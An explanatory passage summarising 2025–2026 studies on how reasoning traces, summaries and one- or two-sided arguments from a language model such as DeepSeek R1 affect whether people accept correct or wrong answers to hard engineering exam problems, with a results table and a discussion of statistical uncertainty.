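Reasoning is hardest to check when readers know too little about the subject. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high school graduates problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong. Each group had 25 people.

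| Shown with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative". This describes the one-sided arguments better than the reasoning, because people who saw the full reasoning accepted more correct answers but no more wrong ones, so they must have found it somewhat informative. Only showing arguments both for and against an answer clearly led people to accept more correct answers and fewer wrong ones. But each percentage is based on about 100 judgements, and by a rough calculation, differences of less than 14 percentage points could be due to chance.

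People called the one-sided arguments helpful in 83.0% of cases and the full reasoning helpful in 56.5%, but the one-sided arguments led them to accept wrong answers most often.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) provides some support for showing people a language model's arguments for each of two possible answers. In an exploratory analysis, when the model's own guess was wrong, people who saw these arguments were more accurate than people who saw none. The study found no evidence that people who talked with the model were more accurate than the model alone.

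Arguments from the same model can't supply facts that the model lacks or gets wrong. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) measures how well a model's justifications help people tell correct answers from wrong ones, and finds that improving the justifications requires outside information suited to the subject. Readers can supply that information for a school problem with a little arithmetic, but most people would need a worked solution from another source for an engineering exam.
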